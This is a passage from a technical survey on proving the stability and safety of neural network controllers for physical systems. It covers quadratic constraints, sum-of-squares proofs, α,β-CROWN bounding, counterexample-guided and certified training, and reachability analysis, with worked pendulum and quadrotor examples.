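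The problem stays linear, apart from the 0-1 variables, only if the plant and V are piecewise linear too. A nonlinear plant needs a piecewise linear approximation, and the proof must account for the approximation error. Li and colleagues describe the method as suited to relatively shallow networks with ReLU-type units. Engineers have also used the method to certify a network by comparing it with a robust predictive controller, without needing a new Lyapunov function.

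### Quadratic constraints

It is possible to avoid the case distinctions altogether by replacing each unit with a weaker description. A ReLU unit's output y = φ(z) always lies between 0 and its input z, and so does a tanh unit's. Both therefore satisfy

φ(z)(z − φ(z)) ≥ 0.

Shah and Cortés (2025), in *Controller Design for Bilinear Neural Feedback Loops*, use a more general form for networks inside a plant model. If the slope of φ always lies between α and β, then for any two inputs p and q

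(φ(p) − φ(q) − α(p − q)) · (β(p − q) − φ(p) + φ(q)) ≥ 0.

Setting α = 0, β = 1 and q = 0 gives back the simpler constraint, since φ(0) = 0.

A one-unit controller shows how such a constraint becomes part of a proof. Let the plant be x(k+1) = 0.5x + u and the control law u = −0.7y with y = max(0, x), and try V = x². The change in V over one step is

(0.5x − 0.7y)² − x² = −0.75x² − 0.7xy + 0.49y².

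This expression is positive for some pairs of x and y, such as x = 0 and y = 1, but the unit never produces those pairs. Adding 0.7y(x − y), which is never negative under the constraint, gives −0.75x² − 0.21y². This total is negative unless x and y are both zero. The original change in V is no larger than this total, so it is negative too.

For a larger network on a linear plant, with V = xᵀPx, the program adds one such term for each unit, with its own non-negative factor. The total is a quadratic function of the states and the units' outputs, and it is negative exactly when a certain matrix is negative definite. That matrix depends linearly on P and the factors, so finding them is a semidefinite program, a type of convex optimisation that standard solvers handle in polynomial time. The solver finds V and the proof together, so the engineer doesn't need to supply a candidate V.

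Ma, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Aperiodic-sampled neural network controllers with closed-loop stability verifications (extended version)*, extend this approach to linear plants with an uncertain part, which they also describe by quadratic constraints. Their controller receives a new measurement only when a rule based on the state triggers one, and they choose the rule's settings to enlarge the ellipsoid proved to be a region of attraction. Their example is an inverted pendulum.

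A proof based only on φ(z)(z − φ(z)) ≥ 0 has to hold for every network whose units satisfy this constraint, including one whose units always output zero. If that network has no constant terms, its output is also zero and the plant runs without control. The constraint alone therefore can't prove stability when the plant is unstable without control.

Consider the plant x(k+1) = 1.2x + u with the law u = −0.7x, written as a network with two ReLU units:

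u = −0.7y₁ + 0.7y₂,  y₁ = max(0, x),  y₂ = max(0, −x).

The closed loop is x(k+1) = 0.5x, but both quadratic constraints also allow y₁ = y₂ = 0 at every x, which would make the state grow by 20% per step. Shah and Cortés's more general inequality allows this case too, because a unit that always outputs zero has slope zero, which is within the permitted range.

Tanh units can be bounded more tightly if their inputs are restricted. If a unit's input stays between −1 and 1, its output is at least 0.76 times the input in magnitude, so a nonzero input cannot produce an output of zero. Ma and colleagues use such local bounds, and the resulting proof holds only in the region where the inputs stay within the assumed range. A smaller region does not tighten the bound for a ReLU unit that switches at the equilibrium, because its output is zero on one side of the switch.

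### Exact encoding and sums of squares

A ReLU unit also has an exact description that uses only polynomials:

y ≥ 0,  y ≥ z,  y(y − z) = 0.

The equation allows only y = 0 or y = z, and the two inequalities select the larger. If the plant's equations are also polynomials, the whole stability condition is polynomial. Writing a polynomial as a sum of squares of other polynomials proves that it is never negative, and finding those squares is again a semidefinite program.

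Korda looks for a V that is never negative and satisfies

V(now) − V(next) − |x|² = (a sum of squares) + (multipliers × constraints).

The multipliers of the equations can be any polynomials, while those of the inequalities must be sums of squares. Along an actual trajectory of the loop, the equation terms are zero and the inequality terms are nonnegative, so the right-hand side is at least zero and V falls by at least |x|² at every step. Summing over the steps shows that the total of all future |x|² is at most the starting value of V, which is finite, so x must converge to zero. V may depend on the outputs of the network's units as well as on the state, so it can be a different polynomial on each side of a kink in the network.

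The two-unit loop that defeated the quadratic constraints now has a short proof. Using the two equations, y₁² = xy₁ and y₂² = −xy₂, one can rewrite the square of y₁ − y₂ − x:

(y₁ − y₂ − x)² = −(y₁ − x)(y₂ + x) − y₁y₂.

The left side is never negative. The inequalities make all four factors on the right non-negative, so the right side is never positive. Both sides must be zero, which means y₁ − y₂ = x and the loop is x(k+1) = 0.5x.

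This proof multiplies inequalities by one another, and Detailleur and colleagues include such products in their search. Korda's timing tests multiplied the inequalities only by constants, and a search limited in this way cannot prove stability in this example with a quadratic V. His random test plants were all linear and stable without control, so the tests did not reveal this limit.

Within that class, Korda found a quadratic V for every stable loop in the tests, which suggests that the undecidable cases are rare in practice. The times below were measured on a laptop for networks with one hidden layer.

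| States | 10 units | 100 units | 200 units | 500 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.6 s | 1.2 s | 3.9 s | 59 s |
| 20 | 0.9 s | 11 s | 32 s | – |
| 30 | 1.4 s | 15 s | 59 s | – |
| 50 | 46 s | – | – | – |

The times shown exclude set-up, and a dash means that set-up alone took more than two hours. Depth was less of an obstacle, as a problem with a ten-state plant and a network of 30 layers with 20 units each took 16 seconds.

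Proofs become much larger as their degree rises. Writing a polynomial of degree 2d in N variables as a sum of squares requires a matrix with (N + d)!/(N! d!) rows. Korda's problem with ten states and 500 units has about 1,040 variables, because each state, command and unit output appears once for the present step and once for the next. With d = 1 the matrix has 1,041 rows, but with d = 2 it has more than half a million. No program can work out in advance what degree will be enough, since that would make stability decidable. But Korda proves that a loop with a sufficiently smooth and steep Lyapunov function of any kind also has a polynomial one on every bounded region.

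### Two examples from 2025

Detailleur and colleagues extend the exact encoding to smooth units. No polynomial equation describes tanh or softplus (a rounded version of ReLU), so earlier work had to enclose them between inequalities. They propose substitutes with nearly the same shape. Their rounded ReLU is

y = z/2 + √(c + z²/4),

which satisfies y(y − z) = c, the ReLU equation with a small positive constant in place of zero.

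The first example is a mass on a spring, with a damping force that levels off at high speed and a motor force limited to between −1 and 1. The controller consists of two rounded ReLU units. The program found a V of degree four, which proves that the mass returns to rest from every starting state.

In the second example, a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five units imitates a robust predictive controller, which supplied 62,500 training examples. The plant has two states:

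x₁(k+1) = x₁ + 0.1x₂,  x₂(k+1) = 1.05x₂ + 0.1u,  with u between −1 and 1.

Once x₂ reaches 2, even the strongest opposing command leaves it at 1.05 × 2 − 0.1 = 2. No controller can therefore stabilise this plant from every starting state, so the proof can only cover a region around the equilibrium. Before starting it, Detailleur and colleagues adjusted the output layer so that the network's command at the equilibrium was exactly zero, and added two units to enforce the limits on u.

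Earlier local methods fixed a region, searched for a Lyapunov function V that decreases there, and then looked for the largest level set that fits inside. They had no systematic way to enlarge the region. Detailleur and colleagues make the region part of the search and require it to be invariant. Optimising everything at once is not a convex problem, so they alternate between enlarging the region with its shape fixed and changing its shape with some of the multipliers fixed. They start from a small ellipse based on the linearised loop, and each step keeps every state that earlier steps certified.

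The program used polynomials of degree six and stopped after seven rounds, when it reached the limits of its numerical precision. The final region was smaller than the one in which the predictive controller works, but it included some states outside the predictive controller's region. The network therefore provably stabilises the plant from some states for which the predictive controller it was trained to imitate has no solution.

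The argument for this method over quadratic constraints is that it describes each unit exactly. An inexact description allows motions that the real loop never makes, and V has to decrease along those too. The two-unit loop shows that exactness can determine whether a proof exists. But both 2025 examples have only two states and at most about a dozen units, so they provide little evidence of how the high-degree version scales.

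### Linear bounds, step by step

The verifier α,β-CROWN takes any function F built from standard operations and tries to prove that F is positive on a box. It does not describe the network exactly or search for a Lyapunov function V. For stability, F combines the plant, the controller and V. In continuous time, F also includes the slope of V, so the program adds the operations that calculate it.

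The function F(x) = 1.2 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x) is simple enough to minimize by hand on the interval from −1 to 1. It equals 1.2 − |x|, so its true minimum is 0.2.

Interval arithmetic is the simplest way to bound F. Each of the two ReLU terms lies between 0 and 1, so F is at least 1.2 − 1 − 1 = −0.8. This bound is valid but too low to prove that F is positive, because it is calculated as if both terms could be 1 at the same time, which would require x to be both 1 and −1.

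Li and colleagues describe the procedure that α,β-CROWN uses instead:

1. Find the range of the input to each nonlinear operation. Here both ReLU units have inputs between −1 and 1.
2. Enclose each nonlinear operation between two straight lines over its range. For a ReLU unit with input z between l and u, where l < 0 < u, the lines are αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), and α can be any number from 0 to 1. In this example the upper line is 0.5z + 0.5. A unit whose input does not change sign is already linear and needs no approximation.
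3. Work backwards from F to x, replacing each operation by one of its lines. A lower bound on F needs the lower line where the operation has a positive coefficient and the upper line where the coefficient is negative. Both coefficients here are −1, so F ≥ 1.2 − (0.5x + 0.5) − (−0.5x + 0.5).
4. Find the lowest value of the resulting linear function on the box, which always occurs at a corner. Here the terms in x cancel and leave F ≥ 0.2, the exact minimum.

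The lines give tighter bounds than intervals because they preserve each unit's dependence on x, so the calculation accounts for one term falling as the other rises. The upper line is also the best bound a mixed-integer solver obtains when its 0-1 variable can take intermediate values. Sines and products have similar enclosures, so the same procedure works for nonlinear plants.

The free slope α matters when a ReLU term has a positive coefficient. For example, the function max(0, x) + max(0, −x) + 0.1 has a minimum of 0.1. Setting α = 1 for one unit and α = 0 for the other gives a lower bound of −0.9, but equal slopes give a lower bound of 0.1. The verifier can optimise these slopes to tighten its bounds.

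### Branch and bound

When the bound on a box is too loose, the program cuts the box in two and bounds each half separately. Even interval arithmetic succeeds in the small example after one cut at zero. For x between 0 and 1, the second ReLU term is zero and the first is at most 1, so F is at least 0.2. The other half works the same way.

In several dimensions, the program has to choose which side of a box to cut. α,β-CROWN often does better than always cutting the longest side by using the linear bound it has just computed. If the bound's slope along state i is aᵢ and the box has length wᵢ in that direction, the program cuts the side with the largest |aᵢ|wᵢ, along which the bound varies most. It can also split a ReLU unit into its on and off cases, much as a mixed-integer solver does. Graphics processors make it practical to bound tens of thousands of boxes at once.

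A run can end in three ways:

- *Verified* means that the bounds are good enough on every box, so the condition holds at every state in the region.
- *Falsified* means that the program has found a state at which the condition fails. It looks for one before computing any bounds, by following the slope of F downhill from many starting states, and it keeps looking as the boxes shrink. If the constant in the example were 0.9 instead of 1.2, it could find x = 1, where F = −0.1.
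- *Unknown* means that time ran out before either of these happened. Interval arithmetic without any cuts would end this way in the example, since −0.8 proves nothing and no counterexample exists.

A falsified result rules out only this V on this level set, and the controller may still be stable. To show that the controller fails, the engineer has to simulate the loop from the state that violated the condition and see whether it fails to converge.

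An "unknown" result becomes more likely as the number of states grows, because each cut halves a box in only one direction. Halving every side twice produces 4ⁿ boxes for n states, which is 16 for the pendulum and 16.8 million for a quadrotor with twelve states. A processor that handles 50,000 boxes at a time would need more than 300 batches for the quadrotor.

How small the boxes must be depends on the margin m by which the condition holds. For a smooth function, the error of a linear bound on a box of side h is at most about Kh², where K measures how sharply the function curves. The bound is good enough once Kh² is below m. If the region has sides of length D, a uniform division therefore needs about

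(D√(K/m))ⁿ

boxes. A margin four times smaller multiplies this number by 2ⁿ. Interval arithmetic has an error proportional to h instead of h², so there the same change multiplies the number by 4ⁿ. A ReLU unit's error also shrinks only in proportion to h, but it arises only in boxes where the unit switches.

The program reduces the total by cutting only where necessary, and a few directions often matter far more than the rest. In the worst case, the total still grows exponentially with n. The plant fixes n, so the engineer can only make the margin larger or the function less curved. Both depend on the weights of the controller and of V, which is the main reason to use the verifier's bounds during training as well as afterwards.

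## Training the controller together with its proof

Engineers who train a network for performance alone, then look for a Lyapunov function V, often find none. Sometimes the closed loop is unstable, so no V exists. In other cases the loop is stable, but every V that decreases along its trajectories is too complicated for the quadratic function or small network the engineer is using to represent it. Even a suitable V may decrease by so small a margin that the verifier runs out of time. Joint training adjusts the controller as well as V, so the engineer can accept any pair in which V proves the controller stable, instead of having to find a V for one fixed network.

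The inverted pendulum shows the difference. Take the law T = −0.5x₁ − dx₂ with d = 0.05, where the earlier law had 0.25. The upright is still stable, with eigenvalues −0.2 ± 1.4i, so some Lyapunov function exists. But the earlier V = 1.25x₁² + 0.5x₁x₂ + 0.375x₂² now changes, near the upright, at the rate

V′ = −x₁² + (1 − 4d)x₁x₂ + (0.5 − 6d)x₂².

With d = 0.05 the last coefficient is +0.2, so V rises as the pendulum swings through the upright. An engineer needs another V unless they can change d.

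### Learning from counterexamples

Most joint training follows a loop called counterexample-guided training:

1. Choose starting weights for the controller and for V.
2. Adjust both sets of weights to reduce the violation of the Lyapunov conditions at a collection of sample states.
3. Search the region for states at which the conditions still fail.
4. Add those states to the collection and return to step 2.
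5. When the search finds no more, have a sound verifier check the whole region.

Two rounds are enough for the pendulum if V stays fixed and only d can change. At d = 0.05 the search finds the state (0, 1), where V′ = 0.2. Each unit of d lowers V′ there by 6, so a gradient step of size 0.006 raises d by 0.036, to 0.086. V′ is now slightly negative at (0, 1), but the search finds a new counterexample at (0.3, 1), where V′ = 0.09. The next step raises d to 0.129, which gives

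V′ = −(x₁ − 0.24x₂)² − 0.22x₂².

This is negative everywhere except at the upright position, so no counterexamples remain in the linearised loop. A real training run changes hundreds or thousands of weights at once, and removing one violation can create another elsewhere.

### From linear laws to networks

Chang, Roohi and Gao (2020), in *Neural Lyapunov Control*, divided the loop between a learner and a falsifier. The learner minimises what they call the Lyapunov risk, which is

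V(0)² + the average over the samples of max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V′(x)).

The risk is zero for any true Lyapunov function. The falsifier is dReal, which searches for violations outside a tiny ball around the equilibrium. If it reports that there are none, this proves that V meets the Lyapunov conditions throughout the region searched. Its tolerance can cause false alarms, but these are harmless because they only add training states. Another term in the risk penalizes steep growth in V with distance from the equilibrium, so that its level sets reach farther out.

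V was a tanh network, but the controller was almost always linear. The controller's weights started from the LQR law because random ones rarely led to good controllers. The plants included a wheeled vehicle following a path, a landing drone and a two-link balancing robot with four states. Later researchers have had trouble reproducing the results for systems with more than two states. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) applies the same approach to a plant model learned from data.

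Dai, Landry and colleagues (2021), in *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control*, made the controller a network too. They also modeled the plant with a network, so that every part of the loop was piecewise linear and a mixed-integer program could check it exactly. The solver returns the state with the largest violation, along with other counterexamples it finds along the way. Training can either add all of these to the samples or directly reduce the largest violation.

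Their formulas build some of the required properties in. The controller is N(x) − N(x*) + u*, clipped to the input limits, where x* is the equilibrium and u* the input that holds the plant there. It therefore always outputs u* at x*. The Lyapunov function has the form

V(x) = N_V(x) − N_V(x*) + |R(x − x*)|₁,

where |·|₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries and R is a trainable matrix that turns no nonzero vector into zero. The last term is there because a piecewise linear network is usually a sloping plane near x*, and so negative on one side. If the network part is 0.3x, for example, it is negative for x < 0, but 0.3x + |x| is positive on both sides.

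Dai and colleagues applied the method to an inverted pendulum and to quadrotors in two and three dimensions. The 3D quadrotor, with twelve states in the standard model, is the largest plant in the early work. However, the proof concerns a network that approximates the quadrotor. The method works only for plants that a continuous control law with limited steepness can stabilise, which rules out a unicycle.

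### Cheaper searches and incomplete measurements

In *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024) removed the slow solver from the training loop. They search for counterexamples using only the gradient of the violation, which a graphics processor can compute for a large batch of states at once. This search can miss counterexamples, so they check the result with α,β-CROWN after training.

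They also stopped penalising violations outside the level set V < ρ, which the final proof does not cover. If F(x) = V(next) − (1 − κ)V(x) and H measures how far the next state lies outside the box, the violation at x is the positive part of

min(max(0, F(x)) + c₀H, ρ − V(x)),

where c₀ is a positive weight. On the 2D quadrotor this change decided whether training worked at all. When the loss required V to fall throughout the box, the search never ran out of counterexamples.

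The certified region can also reach the sides of the box instead of having to fit inside it. In one of their examples, the loop shrinks a two-dimensional state by 10% at every step, and V is the squared distance from the origin. The whole square from −1 to 1 in each coordinate is then a region of attraction, but earlier methods would certify only the circle inside it, which has 79% of the square's area.

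Training on the conditions alone could satisfy them by shrinking the region to almost nothing. Yang and colleagues therefore pick states they want the region to contain and add a penalty when V exceeds ρ at those states. The first states come from the LQR's Lyapunov function, and later ones lie just outside the current region. A further penalty on large weights makes the networks less steep and easier to verify.

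The cheaper search made it possible to train controllers that do not measure the full state. In output feedback, the controller receives only some measurements y = h(x), and an observer estimates the state from them. The observer here is

x̂(k+1) = f(x̂, u) + N_obs(x̂, y − h(x̂)) − N_obs(x̂, 0),

which moves the estimate x̂ forward with the plant's equations and corrects it when the measurements differ from the predicted ones. If the estimate is exact, it stays exact. The verifier has to consider every combination of true state and estimation error, which doubles the number of dimensions.

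Yang and colleagues certified two such loops, the first of their kind. One swings up a pendulum using only measurements of its angle and a torque of at most a third of the maximum gravitational torque. The other holds a 2D quadrotor at a constant height using six lidar rays. The quadrotor model has four states and four estimation errors, so the proof covers eight dimensions. Verification took 94 seconds for the pendulum and 8.9 hours for the quadrotor, although the quadrotor's controller has only two hidden layers of eight units.

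They also found an error in an earlier method that had seemed to certify a six-state model of a vertical take-off aircraft. The method's designers meant to skip only states in which all six coordinates were below 0.1, which make up a millionth of the box. The program instead skipped every state in which any coordinate was below 0.1, which is 47% of the box. The corrected program could not finish training. A sound verifier cannot catch this kind of mistake, because it proves only the statement it is given.

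### Using the verifier's bound as the loss

Removing counterexamples does not necessarily make a network easy to verify. Suppose two units both output max(0, x), and the controller combines them as

u = p · max(0, x) − (p + 0.5) · max(0, x).

The command u is −0.5 max(0, x) for every p, so testing sample states cannot distinguish p = 0 from p = 4.5. But on the interval from −1 to 1, the best upper bound on u from the straight-line method is p/2, which is 2.25 when p = 4.5, even though u is never above zero. The verifier would have to split the interval to get a tighter bound.

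Certified training solves this by including the bound in the loss. For each box, the verifier computes an upper bound on the violation across all states in the box, and training lowers that bound until it is zero or less. The bound is computed through additions and multiplications, so a program can calculate how it depends on every weight. In the example, the bound's slope in p is 0.5, so training would shrink p even though the command stays the same.

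A single bound over the entire region would be too loose to be useful, so CT-BaB, the method in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, starts with a grid of boxes and keeps splitting those it can't yet verify. It tries splitting a box along each dimension and chooses the split that gives the lowest loss. The training loss also includes a small penalty for counterexamples found by gradient search, and another that applies when too few random states lie in the certified region. After training, α,β-CROWN checks the whole region and can start from the boxes already split.

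For the 2D quadrotor with all six states measured, training began with 46,336 boxes and ended with 29 million. At that point, 95.6% of the boxes could be proved without further splitting, and the verifier then proved the rest. The table compares the results with those from the counterexample training of Yang and colleagues. Its volumes are in the units of the states, so they can be compared only within one version of the plant.

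| 2D quadrotor | Training method | Training | Verification | Total | Volume of region |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six states measured | Counterexamples | 8.1 min | 1.1 h | 1.24 h | 3.29 |
| Six states measured | Certified | 1.5 h | 49 s | 1.51 h | 54.39 |
| Lidar only | Counterexamples | 7.5 min | 8.9 h | 9.02 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Lidar only | Certified | 2.0 h | 0.8 h | 2.8 h | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The tutorial by Li and colleagues reports five times faster verification on the 2D quadrotor. The revised CT-BaB paper reports speedups of 80 times with all states measured and 11 times with lidar, but both figures rely on reusing the boxes from training. Without those boxes, verification took 144 seconds with all states measured, still 27 times faster, and had not finished after 12 hours with lidar. Certified training also moves work from verification into training, so the total time for training and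 verification fell only for the lidar version.

The 16-fold and 164-fold gains in volume are as important as the gains in speed, but the certified region still fills only about 1% of the box with all states measured and 0.1% with lidar. The largest case has eight dimensions, the same as for Yang and colleagues.

### Estimating the region first

The box can limit the size of the certified region, which cannot extend beyond it. In *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling*, Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) expand the box during the first stage of training and use counterexamples only in the second.

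The first stage relies on a theorem by Zubov that describes the exact region of attraction, whereas an ordinary Lyapunov function usually finds only part of it. A Zubov function W is zero at the equilibrium, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, approaches 1 at the region's edge, and satisfies

∇W(x) · f(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x))

for some function Ψ that is positive away from the equilibrium. For x′ = −x + x³, the function W = x² satisfies this with Ψ = 2x². It reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, exactly where the region of attraction ends.

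For other plants, one can construct W by adding up the distance from the equilibrium along the whole future trajectory:

W(x) = tanh(a ∫ |x(t)|^p dt).

If the trajectory never converges, the total is infinite and W = 1. Simulating every trajectory to its end would take too long, so Li and colleagues simulate a short stretch of duration T and use the network's own estimate for the remainder:

W(x) = tanh(a ∫₀ᵀ |x(t)|^p dt + tanh⁻¹ W(x(T))).

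Even a stretch of 0.01 seconds helped. Training pushes V towards this value and towards satisfying Zubov's equation, while adjusting the controller to make V fall as fast as possible.

For a cart balancing a pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the box, so almost all training states sampled at random would have fallen outside it. The program instead uses gradient steps to find one batch of states inside the current estimate of the region and another where V is close to 1. At intervals, it simulates trajectories from inside the estimate and stretches the box to contain the farthest states reached by those that converge.

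The second stage uses a gradient search to remove the remaining counterexamples, while penalties keep V from changing much near the equilibrium and at the edge of the box. Verification then covers the band where V lies between c₁ and c₂. Earlier programs found the best levels by repeating the whole verification with different values. This verifier instead adjusts the levels as it runs. When it finds a counterexample, it moves the nearer level just far enough to exclude that state and continues. Boxes it has already proved remain proved, because the condition now applies to fewer states.

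The next table gives average volumes over five runs with different random seeds, alongside the best average among three earlier methods, including CT-BaB and the method of Yang and colleagues.

| Plant | States | Best earlier volume | Two-stage volume | Ratio | Evidence for the two-stage result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator | 2 | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | Proof |
| Double integrator | 2 | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | Proof |
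| Pendulum, large torque | 2 | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | Proof |
| Pendulum, small torque | 2 | 306 | 1,169 | 3.8 | Proof |
| Path tracking, large steering limit | 2 | 24.1 | 122 | 5.1 | Proof |
| Cart and pole | 4 | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | Proof |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | 49.9 | 19,100 | 383 | Search found no counterexample |
| 2D quadrotor | 6 | 44.5 | 6.6 million | 149,000 | Search found no counterexample |
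| Ducted fan | 6 | – | 43,100 | – | Search found no counterexample |
| 3D quadrotor | 12 | – | 1.2 billion | – | Simulated trajectories converged |

Li and colleagues summarise the gain as 5 to 150,000 times, though it is below 5 for several two-state plants. The largest ratio compares a new quadrotor region that has only passed a search for counterexamples with earlier regions that came with proofs. α,β-CROWN did prove, in 58 hours, that the quadrotor's state never leaves a smaller set, V ≤ 0.2. The largest plant with a proof of convergence is the four-state cart and pole. That proof took 21 hours and does not cover the small set V ≤ c₁. Proofs are harder in continuous time because they involve the product of V's slope and the plant's velocity, which is difficult to bound tightly.

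For the 3D quadrotor, longer searches often still found counterexamples, although all of the more than one million simulated trajectories converged. By the 3/n rule, this convergence limits the share of starting states that fail to converge to about three in a million, but only in the simulator and for the sampled distribution.

On the two-state plants, α,β-CROWN took three to four seconds, while dReal took between two minutes and eleven hours. The reported speed-up is 40 to 10,000 times, but the individual timings give speed-ups of 30 to just under 10,000 times. On the cart and pole, dReal returned no answer.

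Tests with parts of the method removed show that good simulation results are weak evidence of provability. With the first stage alone, every sampled trajectory of the cart and pole and of the 2D quadrotor converged in every run, but no run passed even the search for counterexamples. Counterexample training without the first stage failed all the tests, including simulation, as did both stages together when the program chose its training states at random. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) uses a related two-stage scheme for plants whose parameters vary, sampling states and parameters together.

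### Certifying that trajectories converge to one another

A Lyapunov function proves convergence to one equilibrium, but a drone usually has to follow a moving target. Contraction is better suited to this task. A loop is contracting if the distance d between any two of its trajectories shrinks exponentially:

d(t) ≤ e^(−ct) d(0).

If the planned flight is a trajectory of the closed-loop system, the drone converges to it. The certificate is a contraction metric, a matrix M(x) that defines distance near each state. For a tiny gap δ between two trajectories, the squared length δᵀM(x)δ must decrease over time, so it acts as a Lyapunov function for the gap.

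The choice of metric can determine how large a region one can prove to be contracting. For x′ = −x + x³ and ordinary distance, the gap between nearby trajectories shrinks only while |x| is below 0.58. With the metric M = 1/(1 − x²)³, the gap shrinks at the rate c = 1 everywhere between −1 and 1, which is the whole region of attraction.

In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) train one network for the controller and another for the metric. The contraction condition requires a matrix to be negative semidefinite at every state in the region. A verifier can enclose each entry of the matrix in an interval, but the condition must then hold for every matrix within those intervals. With ten state variables, the matrix has 100 entries, so there are 2¹⁰⁰, or more than 10³⁰, ways to set each entry to its highest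 or lowest value. A theorem by Rohn shows that checking 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of these matrices is enough.

They also rearrange the condition so that each quantity appears fewer times, because interval arithmetic treats repeated appearances as independent. In their one-dimensional example, the usual form gives a range from −5.75 to 1.5, which is too wide to prove contraction, while an algebraically equal form gives a range from −5 to 0, which is sufficient.

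Once the resulting loss reaches zero, it certifies that the condition holds throughout the region, so no separate verification is necessary. The test plant was a ten-state quadrotor whose inputs are the rates of change of thrust and of three angles. Training took 644 seconds, during which the region grew in a hundred steps to positions within 10 metres, speeds within 5 metres per second along each axis, and roll and pitch within 22.5 degrees. The program split only the roll and pitch ranges, into 100 boxes, far fewer than the millions that CT-BaB needed for six states, although the two methods prove different things.

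To follow a planned trajectory x′(t) with planned input u′(t), the drone uses

u = π(x) − π(x′(t)) + u′(t),

where π is the trained controller. This takes two evaluations of the network, whereas older contraction controllers had to search for a shortest path between the two states at every step. The guarantee holds if the plan keeps some distance R from the edge of the region and the drone starts within about R/7 of the plan, measured as ordinary distance between states. It does not show that every trajectory starting in the region stays there, and in simulation some left it before returning to the plan. The method also ignores limits on the inputs. Harapanahalli and colleagues leave both problems to future work.

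### What joint training costs

Counterexample training depends heavily on the initial controller. If that controller isn't reasonable, counterexamples accumulate faster than training can remove them, so Chang and colleagues start with LQR. CT-BaB needs no LQR solution to shape its region, and the two-stage method produces its own starting controller. However, the two-stage method still requires carefully chosen loss weights and a carefully chosen simulation time step.

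The loop is not guaranteed to end. A failed run may mean that no suitable pair exists for networks of that size, that training has missed it, or that the verifier's bounds are too loose, and the engineer cannot tell which from the outcome. When Li and colleagues ran the earlier methods with five random seeds each, CT-BaB succeeded once on the cart and pole and twice on the pendulum with small torque. The counterexample method of Yang and colleagues succeeded three times on that pendulum. The two-stage method succeeded in all five runs on both plants. After a failed run, an engineer can train longer or try another seed, but cannot know in advance whether this will help.

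Less is known about how much performance is lost. The training losses of Yang and colleagues and CT-BaB reward a large region and a minimum rate of decrease in V, but contain no term for energy use or passenger comfort. The two-stage method favours quick convergence, since W grows with the total distance from the equilibrium, but it does not penalise control effort. Training may also reject a good controller because the available V cannot certify it, just as the pendulum's velocity gain had to rise even though the original law was already stable.

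Dai and colleagues report that their certified networks outperform LQR, and Chang and colleagues found less oscillation than with LQR on the two-link robot, so joint training can improve on a linear controller. To measure how much performance is lost by requiring a certificate, one would have to compare the certified network with a network of the same size, trained for performance alone and flying the same manoeuvres.

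## Proving that the controlled system avoids unsafe states

A Lyapunov function shows where the closed loop ends up, but many safety requirements concern the states it passes through on the way. A drone must not touch a wall, and the competition pendulum must be within one radian of upright half a second after it starts. Engineers prove that a system meets such requirements in two main ways. Reachability analysis computes, for each moment, a set that contains every state the loop could be in. A barrier certificate is a function that defines a boundary no trajectory can cross.

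### Following a whole set of states

A reachability tool starts from a set of possible starting states, such as the pendulum's box of angles from 1.0 to 1.175 and velocities from 0 to 0.2. It then repeats four steps:

1. Bound the network's commands over all states in the current set.
2. Push the set and those commands through the plant's equations for one control period. This produces one set for the end of the period and another that covers the times in between.
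3. Check whether either set touches the unsafe states.
4. Take the set at the end of the period as the new current set.

The exact reachable set usually has no simple description, so the tool computes an enclosure, a simpler set that contains it. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) gives a short proof by induction that the enclosures contain every state the loop can reach. The starting enclosure contains every starting state. If an enclosure contains every state the loop can be in now, and the next enclosure contains every state that can follow from any state in the current one, then the next enclosure contains every state the loop can be in one period later. Therefore, if no enclosure contains an unsafe state, no trajectory reaches one.

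An enclosure that overlaps the unsafe states proves nothing, because the controlled system may never reach the states in the overlap, so the tool has to return "unknown". To show that a controller fails, the tool must find one starting state whose trajectory breaks the requirement. CORA first looks for one with random simulations. If it finds one, it recomputes that run with guaranteed error bounds, since an ordinary simulation is only approximate.

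### What happens when the link between state and command is lost

Suppose the linear law T = −0.5x₁ − 0.25x₂ controls the pendulum. Over the starting box, the torque lies between −0.64 and −0.5, and the gravity term 2 sin x₁ lies between 1.68 and 1.85. A program that keeps only these two ranges computes that the angular acceleration, 2 sin x₁ + 8T, lies between −3.42 and −2.15. The true range is −3.25 to −2.32, so the computed one is 35% too wide. The program combines the strongest torque with the smallest gravity term, but the torque is strongest only at the largest lean, where the gravity term is also largest.

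Repeating this mistake at every step can make the computed bounds too loose to be useful. Take the earlier plant x(k+1) = 1.2x + u with u = −0.7x, which halves the state at every step, and start with x between −1 and 1. If the program treats x and u as independent, it adds ±1.2 to ±0.7 and gets ±1.9 after one step. After ten steps, the true state is within ±0.001, but the enclosure has grown to ±613.

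### Boxes, zonotopes, polynomial zonotopes and Taylor models

How much of the link is preserved depends on how the tool stores its sets. A *box* keeps a separate range for each state variable. Li and colleagues show how α,β-CROWN can bound the next state of the whole closed loop as one function, which preserves the link between state and command within a step. But storing the result as a box discards any relation between the state variables before the next step. Suppose a plant turns a two-dimensional state by 45 degrees per step. Enclosing a square turned by 45 degrees takes a box √2 times as wide, so after eight steps (one full turn) the box is 16 times as wide as the true set, which has returned to its starting position.

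A *zonotope* is a set of the form

c + β₁g₁ + β₂g₂ + … + β_q g_q,

where c is the centre, the vectors g are called generators, and each factor β can be any number from −1 to 1. A matrix acts on a zonotope exactly, by multiplying the centre and the generators, so rotation causes no growth. Zonotopes also keep the link between state and command. In the example above, x = β and u = −0.7β, so the next state is 1.2β − 0.7β = 0.5β, which is exact.

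A nonlinear unit weakens the link. If a ReLU unit's input z lies between −1 and 1, its output always lies between the parallel lines 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.5. The tool therefore writes the output as

0.5z + 0.25 + 0.25β_new.

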